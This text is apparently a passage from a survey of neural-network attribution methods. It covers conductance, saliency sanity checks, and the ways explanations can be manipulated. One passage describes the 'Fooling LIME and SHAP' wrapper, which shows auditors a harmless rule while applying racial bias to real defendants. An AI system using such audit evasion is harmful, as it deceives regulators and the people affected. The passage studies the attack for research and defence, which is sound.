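The circuit study doesn't explain how GPT-2 recognises that a name should follow "gave a drink to", because its altered sentences kept the grammar of each template. An attribution map made by masking words would at least test whether "gave" matters.

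### Locating a computation is not explaining it

Attribution methods can also score a network's internal components. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define the *conductance* of a hidden neuron h as the part of the integrated gradients that flows through it:

Cond(h) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂h)(∂h/∂xᵢ) dα,

with both slopes measured along the straight line from the reference input r to the actual input x. The conductances of all the neurons in a layer add up to f(x) − f(r). *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) showed that the total is equivalent to integrated gradients computed on the hidden neurons themselves.

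At (1, 1), A's hidden neuron has a conductance of 1. Its activation there is 0, but it fell from 1 on the way from (0, 0), and that fall accounts for the whole rise in the output. B's neurons have conductances of 2 and −1. Conductance therefore separates A from B on an input where the input attributions can't. It still doesn't determine the mechanism. Suppose someone changes B's first neuron to ReLU(x1 + x2 + 5) and subtracts 5 from the output to compensate:

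| | Network A | Network B | Network B after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Integrated gradients at (1, 1)** | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| **Conductance of the hidden neurons at (1, 1)** | 1 | 2 and −1 | 2 and −1 |
| **Output at (−1, 0)** | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The conductances show how much each neuron contributed to the output. The output at (−1, 0) depends on where the first neuron switches on, which the conductances don't include.

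The same gap appears in large networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues ranked the filters of an Inception image classifier by conductance for 100 photographs. On average, they had to remove 3.7 of these filters to change the predicted label. When they ranked the filters by an earlier influence score instead, removing the top ten changed the label for only 5 of the 100 photographs. Conductance was good at finding filters that mattered, but the researchers had to look at examples to learn what those filters responded to. The examples suggested that one detected glare and another detected red areas.

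In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) treated the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3 as players in a game whose payoff is the network's accuracy. Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. These results show where the network is vulnerable but not why. A filter could be critical because it detects something useful or because many later filters depend on its output.

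*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) uses the term *component attribution* for the general task of predicting how much each component affects a given output. Its method, COAR, uses a linear approximation, so Zhang and colleagues class it with LIME. Component attribution is better seen as one stage of reverse engineering than as a key branch of mechanistic interpretability, which is how Zhang and colleagues treat it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: splitting the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. Component attribution can show which parts are worth describing. In GPT-2 small, path patching located the name movers, but researchers needed the copying test and the altered sentences to establish what these heads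 did and how they worked with the others.

Researchers have had more success scaling up methods that find important components than methods that explain what those components do. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) applies a head-level analysis to the same name task in EuroLLM 1.7B Instruct, which has more than ten times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. Changing where a single head attended increased the logit difference by more than 57%. A gradient-based score made the search manageable, since the top 3% of candidate changes included every one that moved the logit difference by more than 0.60. The analysis ranks heads by influence without assigning each a role in a circuit. Barez and colleagues describe newer methods that automatically trace connections between latents, one prompt at a time. Most circuit-finding methods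 still explain the choice of a single token, and behaviour that unfolds over a long answer remains hard to analyse.

### When the input is the right thing to ask about

Sharkey and colleagues associate methods such as LIME and integrated gradients with asking why a model made a particular decision, and mechanistic interpretability with asking how it solves a whole class of problems. Often only the first question matters. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues had enough reason to distrust their newsgroup classifier once they knew it relied on the word "Posting", even without knowing which weights were responsible.

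The same is true of the two small networks. If x1 and x2 are pixel brightnesses, which can't be negative, then A and B are interchangeable for anyone who only uses their outputs. An explanation that distinguished between them would give that person a detail they don't need.

Barez and colleagues recommend input attribution for triage, debugging and initial audits, because mechanistic analysis takes far more computation and research time. They consider the extra work necessary when a conclusion has to hold beyond the tested inputs, such as verifying that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A developer who only wants to know whether GPT-2's answer depends on both names can mask the words one at a time, which takes about a dozen runs of the model.

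## What did randomization tests show about saliency maps?

A saliency map can help someone debug a network only if the map depends on what the network has learned. You can't tell whether it does by looking at it, because the most convincing maps trace the outlines of objects, which simple image-processing software can do without any network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued that visual appeal had often guided the development of saliency methods. They proposed destroying what the network has learned, computing the map again and checking whether it changes.

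In one medical example, researchers used guided backpropagation to explain an Inception v4 network's output for a single X-ray. The network had been trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. The researchers then replaced all the network's weights with random numbers and repeated the procedure. They could see no difference between the two maps. The first map was therefore not evidence that the trained network relied on the right bones, since a network that had learned nothing produced a map that looked the same.

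### Random weights and shuffled labels

The model-parameter test replaces trained weights with random ones. In the cascading version, Adebayo and colleagues started at the output layer and worked down towards the input, randomizing one more layer at each step. In the layer-by-layer version, they randomized a single layer and kept the trained weights in the others. This shows which layers a map depends on.

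The data test compares maps from a network trained on the true labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. The researchers trained the second network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of its training images. It can only have memorised these labels, and it does no better than guessing on new images. If the two networks' maps match, the maps can't be explaining how images relate to labels. For instance, if a map of a CT scan stays the same after researchers retrain the network on randomly assigned diagnoses, it doesn't explain how the scan relates to the right diagnosis.

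The largest network in the main experiments was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Its top five predictions included the correct label 93.9% of the time. The researchers randomized this network in 17 steps. They also used a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, each trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). On the digits, the convolutional network was 99.2% accurate and the fully connected one was 98.7% accurate.

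Adebayo and colleagues used four measures to compare maps. Two were rank correlations, which measure how closely two maps agree on the order of the pixels by importance, one using the signs of the scores and the other ignoring them. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares patterns in small windows, and the fourth compared the directions of edges. To calibrate these measures, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise. All four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero, so a value near zero means that two maps have nothing in common.

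| Method | After randomizing the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradient** | The map changes | The map changes |
| **Grad-CAM** | The map changes | The map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| **Gradient times input, integrated gradients** | The signs change, but the object's outline stays visible | The signs change, but the object's outline stays visible |
| **Guided backpropagation** | The map hardly changes | The map changes somewhat but still gives positive scores to most of the digit |
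| **Guided Grad-CAM**, the product of the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps | The map hardly changes | Not described separately |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that gradients and Grad-CAM pass, while guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM fail. But when they measured Inception v3 by SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar to the originals as guided backpropagation's did, perhaps because a coarse, smooth heat map has little local detail to lose. Whether Grad-CAM passes therefore depends on the similarity measure. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) reported different maps for guided backpropagation and confirmed that an error in the original code had kept the maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM identical when early layers changed. Guided backpropagation still fails after the correction, because in their own experiments its map stayed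 the same after they randomized the last layer.

### When only the signs change

Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. In their saliency maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the outline was still recognisable after several blocks of Inception v3 had been given random weights. The rank correlation between the original and new maps also stayed high when signs were ignored, but with signs included it dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

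The small network f = 1 − h shows how this can happen. Suppose randomization changes the weight on the hidden neuron from −1 to 0.5, so that the function becomes 1 + 0.5h. As the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output now falls from 1.5 to 1 instead of rising from 0 to 1. The integrated gradient for each input at (1, 1) changes from 0.5 to −0.25. But if software drops the signs and rescales each map so that its largest value is 1, the two networks' maps look the same, with both inputs at full brightness.

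The outline comes from multiplying by the input. An MNIST digit has a background of zeros, so with a black reference input each background pixel scores 0 whatever the network does, and the digit stands out. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed that the input's structure dominates such products even when random vectors replace the gradient. The zeros are correct, but the digit's shape is not evidence that the network has learned to recognise digits. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the developers of integrated gradients, replied in 2018 that their method passes the cascading test if one keeps the signs of the attributions.

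### Why an edge detector looks like an explanation

Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and requires no training. The images were strikingly similar, especially for guided backpropagation and its variants. Edges often lie on the object that gives a photograph its label, so an edge map seems to explain the prediction. Someone who already expects the network to rely on the bird in a photograph will take the bird's outline as confirmation.

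Edges can appear even in a plain gradient map of an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one small filter over the image, applies ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Suppose, in a one-dimensional version, that the filter has the arbitrary weights −2, 1 and 2, and the image is a single row of pixels whose brightness drops from 5 to 1. Where the brightness is constant, the filter's response is positive and every neuron is active, so each pixel has the same gradient, −2 + 1 + 2 = 1. At the drop, the responses are −3 and −7, so two neurons switch off. The gradients of the four pixels around the drop become 3, 2, −2 and −1, while the others stay at 1. The map therefore marks the edge even though the filter was not trained to detect it.

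These gradients are correct for this network. The edge appears because the filter is local and ReLU switches at the boundary. Many other filters would also mark the same edge. A convolutional network trained to recognise birds has the same local structure, so a clean outline in its saliency map may come from the architecture and the photograph alone.

### Guided backpropagation copies the image

A theory of guided backpropagation appeared the same year. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) analysed a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and an output layer, all with random weights. Let y be one patch of the image, w one filter, and V the weight that connects that filter's response at that patch to the class score. Guided backpropagation then draws, at the position of each patch, a picture proportional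 to

Σ max(V, 0) × w × [w·y > 0],

where the sum runs over all the filters. The bracket keeps only filters that are active on the patch, and max(V, 0) is the extra rule that blocks negative signals.

Each random filter looks like noise, but the active ones have something in common, since they all point to the same side as y. When there are many of them, everything else about them averages out:

average of w × [w·y > 0] = (c/√2π) × y/‖y‖,

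with c the standard deviation of the weights. The average is a copy of the patch, apart from its scale. Put together, the patches approximately reproduce the photograph, and they do so for every class. In a plain gradient map, V can be negative as well as positive, so the copies cancel and leave only noise.

This copying needs few filters, but only if they are small, so that each has only a small patch to reproduce. Nie and colleagues calculated that about a thousand colour filters of 3 by 3 pixels, at most, are needed to keep the error below 0.1. In their experiments, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden neurons gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

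The argument is weaker for trained networks, because their filters aren't random. Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation recovers only part of the image in these networks. The first layers respond mainly to edges, later layers filter out more, and the map consists of the patches that remain. This filtering is nearly the same for every class. When the researchers made a tiny, deliberate change to a photograph of a panda so that the network VGG-16 labelled it "busby", the gradient map changed greatly but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed. The guided map also looked almost the same when they kept the trained convolutional layers and randomized the fully connected layers after them. The guided map therefore shows which parts of the image get through the trained convolutional layers, but almost nothing about how the network turns those parts into a label.

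### How a backward pass loses the later layers

Several methods, including guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), alter the backward pass. Some versions of LRP divide each neuron's relevance only among the inputs that contributed positively. Sixt and colleagues showed that repeating this step over many layers erases what the last layers contributed to the saliency map.

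Suppose a signal of two numbers passes back through several layers, each of which turns (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b). A signal that starts as (1, 0) becomes (2, 1), then (5, 4), then (14, 13). One that starts as (0, 1) becomes (1, 2), then (4, 5), then (13, 14). The two signals start with nothing in common, but after three layers they would produce almost the same picture.

The same thing happens with larger layers as long as every entry in their matrices is positive or zero, apart from some special cases. The product of the matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, C = cγᵀ, where c and γ are fixed vectors. Any signal v from the later layers then arrives at the input as

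Cv = (γ·v) c.

The later layers affect only the number γ·v, which rescales the whole map. Software normally rescales maps before displaying them, so the later layers can change at most the sign of the displayed map. Negative entries can prevent the collapse because they let signals cancel. In a real network, the collapse is gradual. Convolutions slow it because neurons at distant positions share few inputs.

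Sixt and colleagues sent pairs of random signals backwards through VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network to measure how closely their directions converged. For nearly all the altered backpropagation methods, the two signals ended up with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative contributions affect each other, and when the researchers removed that interaction, its signals converged too.

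When a method's signal collapses, its map doesn't depend on the class. Sixt and colleagues compared maps for the correct class and a random class, using 200 images. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the two maps was very close to 1 for the methods that collapse and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, a common version of LRP produced nearly identical explanations for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people had noticed the problem because standard test images contain a single object and nobody knows what the correct map should look like.

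*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) criticises the earlier theories for describing known behaviour without predicting anything new. It proposes that these maps show the input information a network uses, not a score for each input. That would fit Nie and colleagues' finding that trained convolutional layers determine which patches appear. It would also help explain why such maps have sometimes exposed spurious correlations despite failing the randomization tests.

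### Does the result depend on the task?

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that on some tasks, similar maps from a trained network and one with random weights reveal nothing about the saliency method. An MNIST image, for example, contains only a digit. A correct map of the trained network should highlight that digit, and a map of the random network may highlight it too if the network forms a reasonable representation of the image. They argued that ImageNet photographs, which mostly show one centred object, could have the same problem.

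They treated the task as a confounder, a hidden common cause, because it determines both the trained network and the images used for the test. Their modified check averages over several tasks t that could have produced the image x:

Σₜ P(t | x) × [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)].

S is the saliency map, Mₜ is the network trained on task t, and M′ is a network with random weights. A method passes if the average difference between its maps for the two networks isn't zero.

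Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks in which part of the image is irrelevant. In the first, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each image of a digit, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. In the second, they put two small photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label only the object from one group of classes, in this case the espresso. In both tasks, plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and their maps looked different from those of the random network. Both methods therefore passed, and Yona and Greenfeld saw no reason in the sanity checks to prefer one over the other.

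Their result refutes the broad claim that guided backpropagation is independent of what a network has learned, but it is easier to reconcile with the earlier theory than it first seems. They compared trained networks with fully random ones and, for the photographs, also with a network that hadn't yet been trained on the new task. The convolutional layers differ between these networks too, so a map that depends only on those layers can pass the comparison. The experiment therefore doesn't show that guided backpropagation depends on the last layer, which is where Sixt and colleagues found that it fails. The evidence also consists mostly of example images.

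Test results also depend on the network's architecture, so a result from one kind of network can't be assumed to hold for transformers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the parameter test to three networks that locate objects in photographs, and rated by eye how much the maps changed. Guided backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, 5 on SSD and 1 on Faster R-CNN. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLU neurons, so the rule that blocks negative signals never applies and the method reduces to the plain gradient. Guided backpropagation in its original form would also reduce to the plain gradient on GPT-2, whose neurons use a smooth function instead of ReLU.

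### Noise gets the best score

Even on a suitable task, the similarity measures can mislead. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) pointed out that one factor in the SSIM of two maps A and B is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. For two independent maps of random noise, the covariance is 0 and the factor is close to 0 as well. A method that ignored the network and printed random numbers would therefore get an almost perfect result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives plain gradient maps an advantage that has nothing to do with accuracy.

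Binder and colleagues also argued that a good map should often change little when layers are randomized from the top down. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no later layer can use it, so a faithful method must give it a low score whether the later layers are trained or random. Strong activations also tend to stay important under random weights. Suppose two groups have the same number of activations, but those in one group are ten times as strong. By Binder and colleagues' formula, when the stronger group's total contribution to a randomly weighted neuron is positive, the weaker group's contribution matches or exceeds it only about 3% of the time.

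In some architectures, randomizing a layer hardly changes the output. ResNet-34 has skip connections, which carry activations past a layer and add them to its result. When Binder and colleagues randomized one of its late layers, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly related to the original scores, so an explanation that stayed the same was partly correct. A transformer's residual stream also carries activations past every layer, so anyone who randomizes a transformer one layer at a time should first check how much its output has changed.

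Several of these researchers had helped to develop LRP, one of the methods that do badly in the randomization tests, but they also presented experimental evidence. Using three image networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they blurred the 30 regions that each map rated highest and measured how far the network's score fell. The score fell much further with guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP than with plain gradients, gradient times input or integrated gradients. This is good evidence that these maps locate regions that matter, but weaker evidence that they explain a particular label, because in a photograph with one object, a map of its prominent edges would also highlight regions whose loss lowers the score. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that blurred images aren't natural inputs, so the blurring test is imperfect too.

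They recommend using the randomization test only to detect whether a map changes at all, not to rank methods that pass. *LightX3ECG* (2022), which describes a system for classifying heart recordings, makes the kind of comparison they warn against. After randomizing the final layer, its researchers found that maps from their version of Grad-CAM had correlations of 0.10 and 0.11 with the originals on two datasets, compared with 0.16 and 0.18 for SHAP. The researchers counted the lower correlations in their method's favor, but added noise could also have lowered them.

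Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two revised versions of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT uses sampling to reduce the effect of noise. Efficient MPRT drops the similarity measure and checks whether the explanation becomes more complex once all the weights are random. An earlier workshop version, *Sanity Checks Revisited*, reports that both give more reliable results than the original test. Efficient MPRT may miss the failure that Sixt and colleagues found, since it randomizes the whole network at once. Guided backpropagation might pass it, because Nie and colleagues found that its maps of a random VGG-16 contained every fine detail of the image, while its maps of the trained network left out much of the background.

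### What a pass or a fail justifies

A map that doesn't change when the network's behaviour does can't explain that behaviour. To establish a failure, a researcher has to confirm that the output changed and compare signed scores. The failure then counts against uses that depend on the randomized part of the network. If a map stays the same when the last layer is randomized, it can't explain why the network answered "wolf" and not "husky". It may still show which image patches the early layers respond to, and Sixt and colleagues accept that this could be enough for some medical scans, where local detail predicts the disease and the image contains no competing evidence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists guided backpropagation as its example of a sanity-check failure, which is a fair warning against using the method to explain a choice between classes.

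Passing a randomization test establishes much less than failing one. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, calls sensitivity to a model's parameters necessary for correctness but not sufficient. Random noise passes, and so would a method that computed accurate attributions and then reversed their signs. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists the parameter test as a measure of fidelity and says it can be applied to any kind of explanation that has a suitable similarity measure. Researchers have since applied the test to sparse autoencoders, where passing has the same limits.

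Showing that a saliency map is correct requires cases where we already know which parts of the image the network uses. Yona and Greenfeld's pairs of photographs come close, because a network can label them accurately only by relying on the espresso and ignoring the baboon. A map that highlights the baboon is therefore wrong, even if it changes a lot when the network's weights change.

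## What else can go wrong with attributions and surrogates?

A saliency method can pass the randomization tests and still mislead its users. Plain gradients pass them, but an engineer can modify a classifier so that its gradient maps show almost anything, without changing its predictions. SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients also have weaknesses, some of which follow from the properties that made the methods attractive.

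### Moving the zero point

An image file can store black as 0 and white as 1, or black as −1 and white as 0. The choice makes no difference to a network whose first layer allows for it. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, turned this fact into a test. They added a constant vector m to every input and adjusted the constant b of each first-layer neuron to compensate:

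wᵀ(x + m) + (b − wᵀm) = wᵀx + b.

Each neuron receives the same total as before, so the output and its gradient don't change either. An explanation of the prediction shouldn't change.

The researchers used a network that classified 98.3% of MNIST digits correctly, and lowered every pixel value by 1. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation produced the same maps before and after the shift, but gradient times input did not. Integrated gradients produced the same map when the reference input was a black image, but not when it was all zeros, because zero means black in one encoding and white in the other. For the small network f = min(1, x1 + x2), gradient times input gives scores of 0.2 and 0.3 at (0.2, 0.3). If both inputs shift down by 1 and the network is adjusted to keep the output at 0.5, the scores become −0.8 and −0.7.

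A black reference image doesn't help if the shift differs from pixel to pixel. Kindermans and colleagues drew a cat and solved for the shift that would make gradient times input equal to the drawing s:

m = s / (∂f/∂x) − x.

The shift was kept between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. The maps explaining the digit then visibly contained a cat, both for gradient times input and for integrated gradients with either reference. PatternAttribution was unaffected because it derives its reference from the covariance of the data.

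The remedy is to choose a reference input that suits the task and the way the data are encoded. If the reference shifts with the data, from r to r + m, integrated gradients don't change, because x − r and the slopes along the path stay the same. Kindermans and colleagues add that normalising the data can undo a known shift, but they doubt that it can handle every transformation. They also point out that anyone would notice a cat on the attribution map of a digit, but a similar distortion in the scores for audio or text could easily go unnoticed.

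### Adding one function to every logit

A classifier computes a logit fᵢ for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities pᵢ. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, considered what happens if someone adds the same function g(x) to every logit:

exp(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + g) = eᵍ exp(fᵢ) / (eᵍ Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)) = pᵢ.

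Adding the same smooth function g(x) to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged for every input, but changes the gradient of each logit from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇g. Suppose a two-class network has the logits min(1, x1 + x2) and 0. At (1, 1), the first logit has a slope of 0 with respect to both x1 and x2. Adding 5x1 to both logits changes those slopes to 5 and 0, so x1 now appears to decide the outcome.

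*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes such an alteration to VGG19, an ImageNet classifier. Heat maps computed from the altered network's logits tended to look the same whatever the class, and in one example they kept highlighting the upper left corner. The alteration didn't change heat maps computed from the network's probabilities.

It therefore seems best to explain a quantity from which g cancels, such as a probability or, as in the GPT-2 name study, the difference between two logits. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid the gradients of single logits, but they also note that the gradient of the loss is close to zero when the network is very confident, so noise can dominate it. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found no single best quantity to explain, since Grad-CAM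 and its relatives tend to do better with probabilities, while integrated gradients and similar methods do better with logits.

Ordinary training doesn't add an arbitrary g, and logit gradients often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the gradients look sensible because logits also carry information about how typical an image is of each class. They trained one network to represent this information more accurately, then used its gradients to identify the pixels that matter least to an ordinary network. Those gradients worked better for this than the ordinary network's own. A gradient map may therefore look reasonable for reasons that have little to do with how the network chooses between classes.

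### Attacks on the image and on the explainer

Someone may be able to change a saliency map by altering only the image, without touching the network. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for small changes to an image that would alter its saliency map as much as possible, while keeping the predicted label the same and every pixel change within a set limit. The search took 300 small steps, each in the direction that altered the map most. In one example, the network still labelled a photograph "trailer truck", but the map now highlighted a cloud above the truck instead of the truck itself.

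Even random noise changed which pixels scored highest. The researchers took 512 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly, and randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels were still in the top 1,000 afterwards, whether the scores came from plain gradients, DeepLIFT or integrated gradients. The overall shape of the maps stayed much the same, however, so they look more stable to a person than that figure suggests.

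Integrated gradients were the hardest of the three methods to attack, and the small network suggests why. When the input moves from (0.49, 0.5) to (0.51, 0.5), the output rises from 0.99 to 1 and both gradients drop from 1 to 0. The integrated gradients from (0, 0) hardly change, going from 0.49 and 0.50 to about 0.505 and 0.495, because they average the slopes along the whole path.

Ghorbani and colleagues say that the maps aren't wrong. The gradient correctly describes the network at each of the two images, but the network's local behavior changes abruptly between them. A doctor who uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy needs an explanation that also holds for a nearly identical scan, which a gradient isn't guaranteed to provide.

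LIME and SHAP are open to a different attack, because they question a model using synthetic inputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, imagined a company that wants to deploy a biased classifier f and must let a regulator query it. The company wraps f in a second classifier:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise,

where ψ is a harmless rule. To build the detector, the researchers made synthetic copies of real records in the way that LIME or SHAP would, and trained a forest of 100 decision trees to tell the copies from the originals.

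They tried this on records of 6,172 defendants in Florida. The biased rule predicted reoffending for every African-American defendant and for nobody else, and ψ used one or two made-up features unrelated to race. They built similar classifiers for crime and credit data. They report that standard LIME and SHAP didn't identify the sensitive feature as important for any test case.

An auditor with real records could expose this classifier without LIME or SHAP by comparing its predictions across races, because it still applies the biased rule to real defendants. LIME and SHAP missed the bias because they mostly tested the classifier on inputs where it was harmless. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack. Any defence that relies on synthetic inputs has to make them hard to distinguish from real ones.

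### When methods disagree

Explanations can also conflict when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used LIME, SHAP or gradient methods in their daily work. Twenty-two of them almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. They compared the top features, their order and their signs, but rarely the scores, which 24 of them thought weren't comparable. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a denial in one loan explanation and against it in another.

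Krishna and colleagues used these complaints to define six measures of agreement between explanations. The simplest, *feature agreement*, is the fraction of the top k features that two explanations share. If three features appear in both top fives, feature agreement is 0.6. A stricter measure, *rank agreement*, counts a shared feature only if it holds the same position in both lists. Using these measures, they compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed, whatever the type of model or data.

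They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. Both samples were small, so the percentages are rough, but the conflicts were evidently familiar and few people had a principled way to settle them.

Some of these conflicts, like the one between scores of 0 and 0.5 at (1, 1), disappear once the user specifies the question. This can happen even when the scores have opposite signs. Take a model with one feature and the output min(3x, 2 − x), which rises until x = 0.5 and then falls. At x = 1, the gradient is −1, but integrated gradients from 0 give +1, because the output is 1 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 0. An applicant who asks whether to raise x needs the gradient, while someone who asks why the output is higher than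 at x = 0 needs integrated gradients.

Axioms such as completeness rule out some sets of scores, but Wang and colleagues warn in their review of gradient methods that satisfying these axioms doesn't guarantee a useful explanation.

Karimi (2026) argues in *Position* that explanations have a ground truth, contrary to the common view, and that it is the causal model of the system being explained. He sorts requests for explanation into those about the data, how the model works and a single decision, which helps clarify what is being asked. His proof that the true causal model would answer them all is less helpful, because he defines a correct answer as one that matches that model, and a bank customer or a regulator seldom has it.

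*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) takes a more practical approach by training the model so that different explanation methods agree about it. The developer can set how much disagreement to accept. This doesn't help with a model that is already in use, and two methods can agree and both be misleading.

Retraining a model can also change how a single method ranks its features. Suppose two columns of a table, such as income and tax paid, carry almost the same information. One training run may rely mostly on income and the next mostly on tax, with equal accuracy. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a proof that in this situation no ranking can be faithful to each trained model, stable across models and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. The core of the proof takes four lines, and software has checked it. An analyst can give up completeness by leaving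 income and tax unranked relative to each other, and so keep the other two properties.

### What complete and linear methods cannot tell a user

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a result that applies to one model and one method at a time. It covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness is familiar from integrated gradients. A method is *linear* if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

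The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output responds when feature j moves within a distance δ of its present value. The user has two candidate behaviours in mind, such as "rises" and "falls", and must choose between them from the attributions alone. Let the specificity be the lowest probability of a correct choice over all models with the first behaviour, and the sensitivity the lowest probability over all models with the second. Then

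specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no way of reading the scores comes with a better guarantee than guessing.

There are two assumptions. The reference inputs must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as a black image normally does. The class of models must also include models that behave in any specified way inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

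The proof works because a model can combine any local behaviour with any score. At x = 1, the model min(3x, 2 − x) is falling, while the model that outputs x is rising. Both go from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, so completeness requires a score of 1 for both. Linearity extends the argument to many features, since a model's output can depend on just one of them.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common tasks. In *recourse*, a user wants to know whether raising or lowering a feature, such as a credit score, would improve the result. In *spurious feature identification*, the user wants to know whether a feature that should be irrelevant, such as a watermark on an X-ray, affects the output at all. A complete and linear method isn't guaranteed to do better than guessing at either task. They cite a study of clinical trials whose researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values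 that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit. That conclusion doesn't follow from the values.

A guarantee has to hold for the worst model, and the methods might work better on ordinary ones, so the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested both tasks by moving features up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets. No method did well on the three image datasets, but the test treated single pixels as features, and people usually read a saliency map by region.

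Attribution methods still have uses despite the theorem. If the model is linear, most methods recover its behaviour exactly. For a small enough change, the plain gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients still divide the difference between the model's output and its reference output among the features. Stronger assumptions about the data or the training could also rule out the models on which these methods fail.

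Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend a direct approach, which is to define the task and then query the model. To find out whether a feature matters, the user tries n random values near the present one and checks whether the output moves. If the output can't change faster than L times the feature, and a change of ε counts as an effect, they show that the test detects an effect with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

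The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may vary together. For ten watermark pixels, with L = 1, pixel changes of up to 5% and an effect of at least 1%, they estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 runs. For a single feature with the same settings, their formula gives a 92% detection rate after five runs, so someone who already knows which feature to worry about may not need an attribution method.

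## Is ablating a component the same operation as occluding an input?

Occlusion replaces part of the input to see how the output changes, and ablation does the same to a component's activation. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) provides a scheme for comparing the two. It describes 26 explanation methods that remove parts of the input, including occlusion, LIME and SHAP, and defines each by three choices: how it removes the parts, which output it measures, and how it summarises the effects.

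In practice, removing a part means putting something else in its place. Write u(S) for the watched output when only the parts in the set S keep their original values. Occlusion scores part i by

u(all parts) − u(all parts except i).

One could also start with everything removed and put a single part back:

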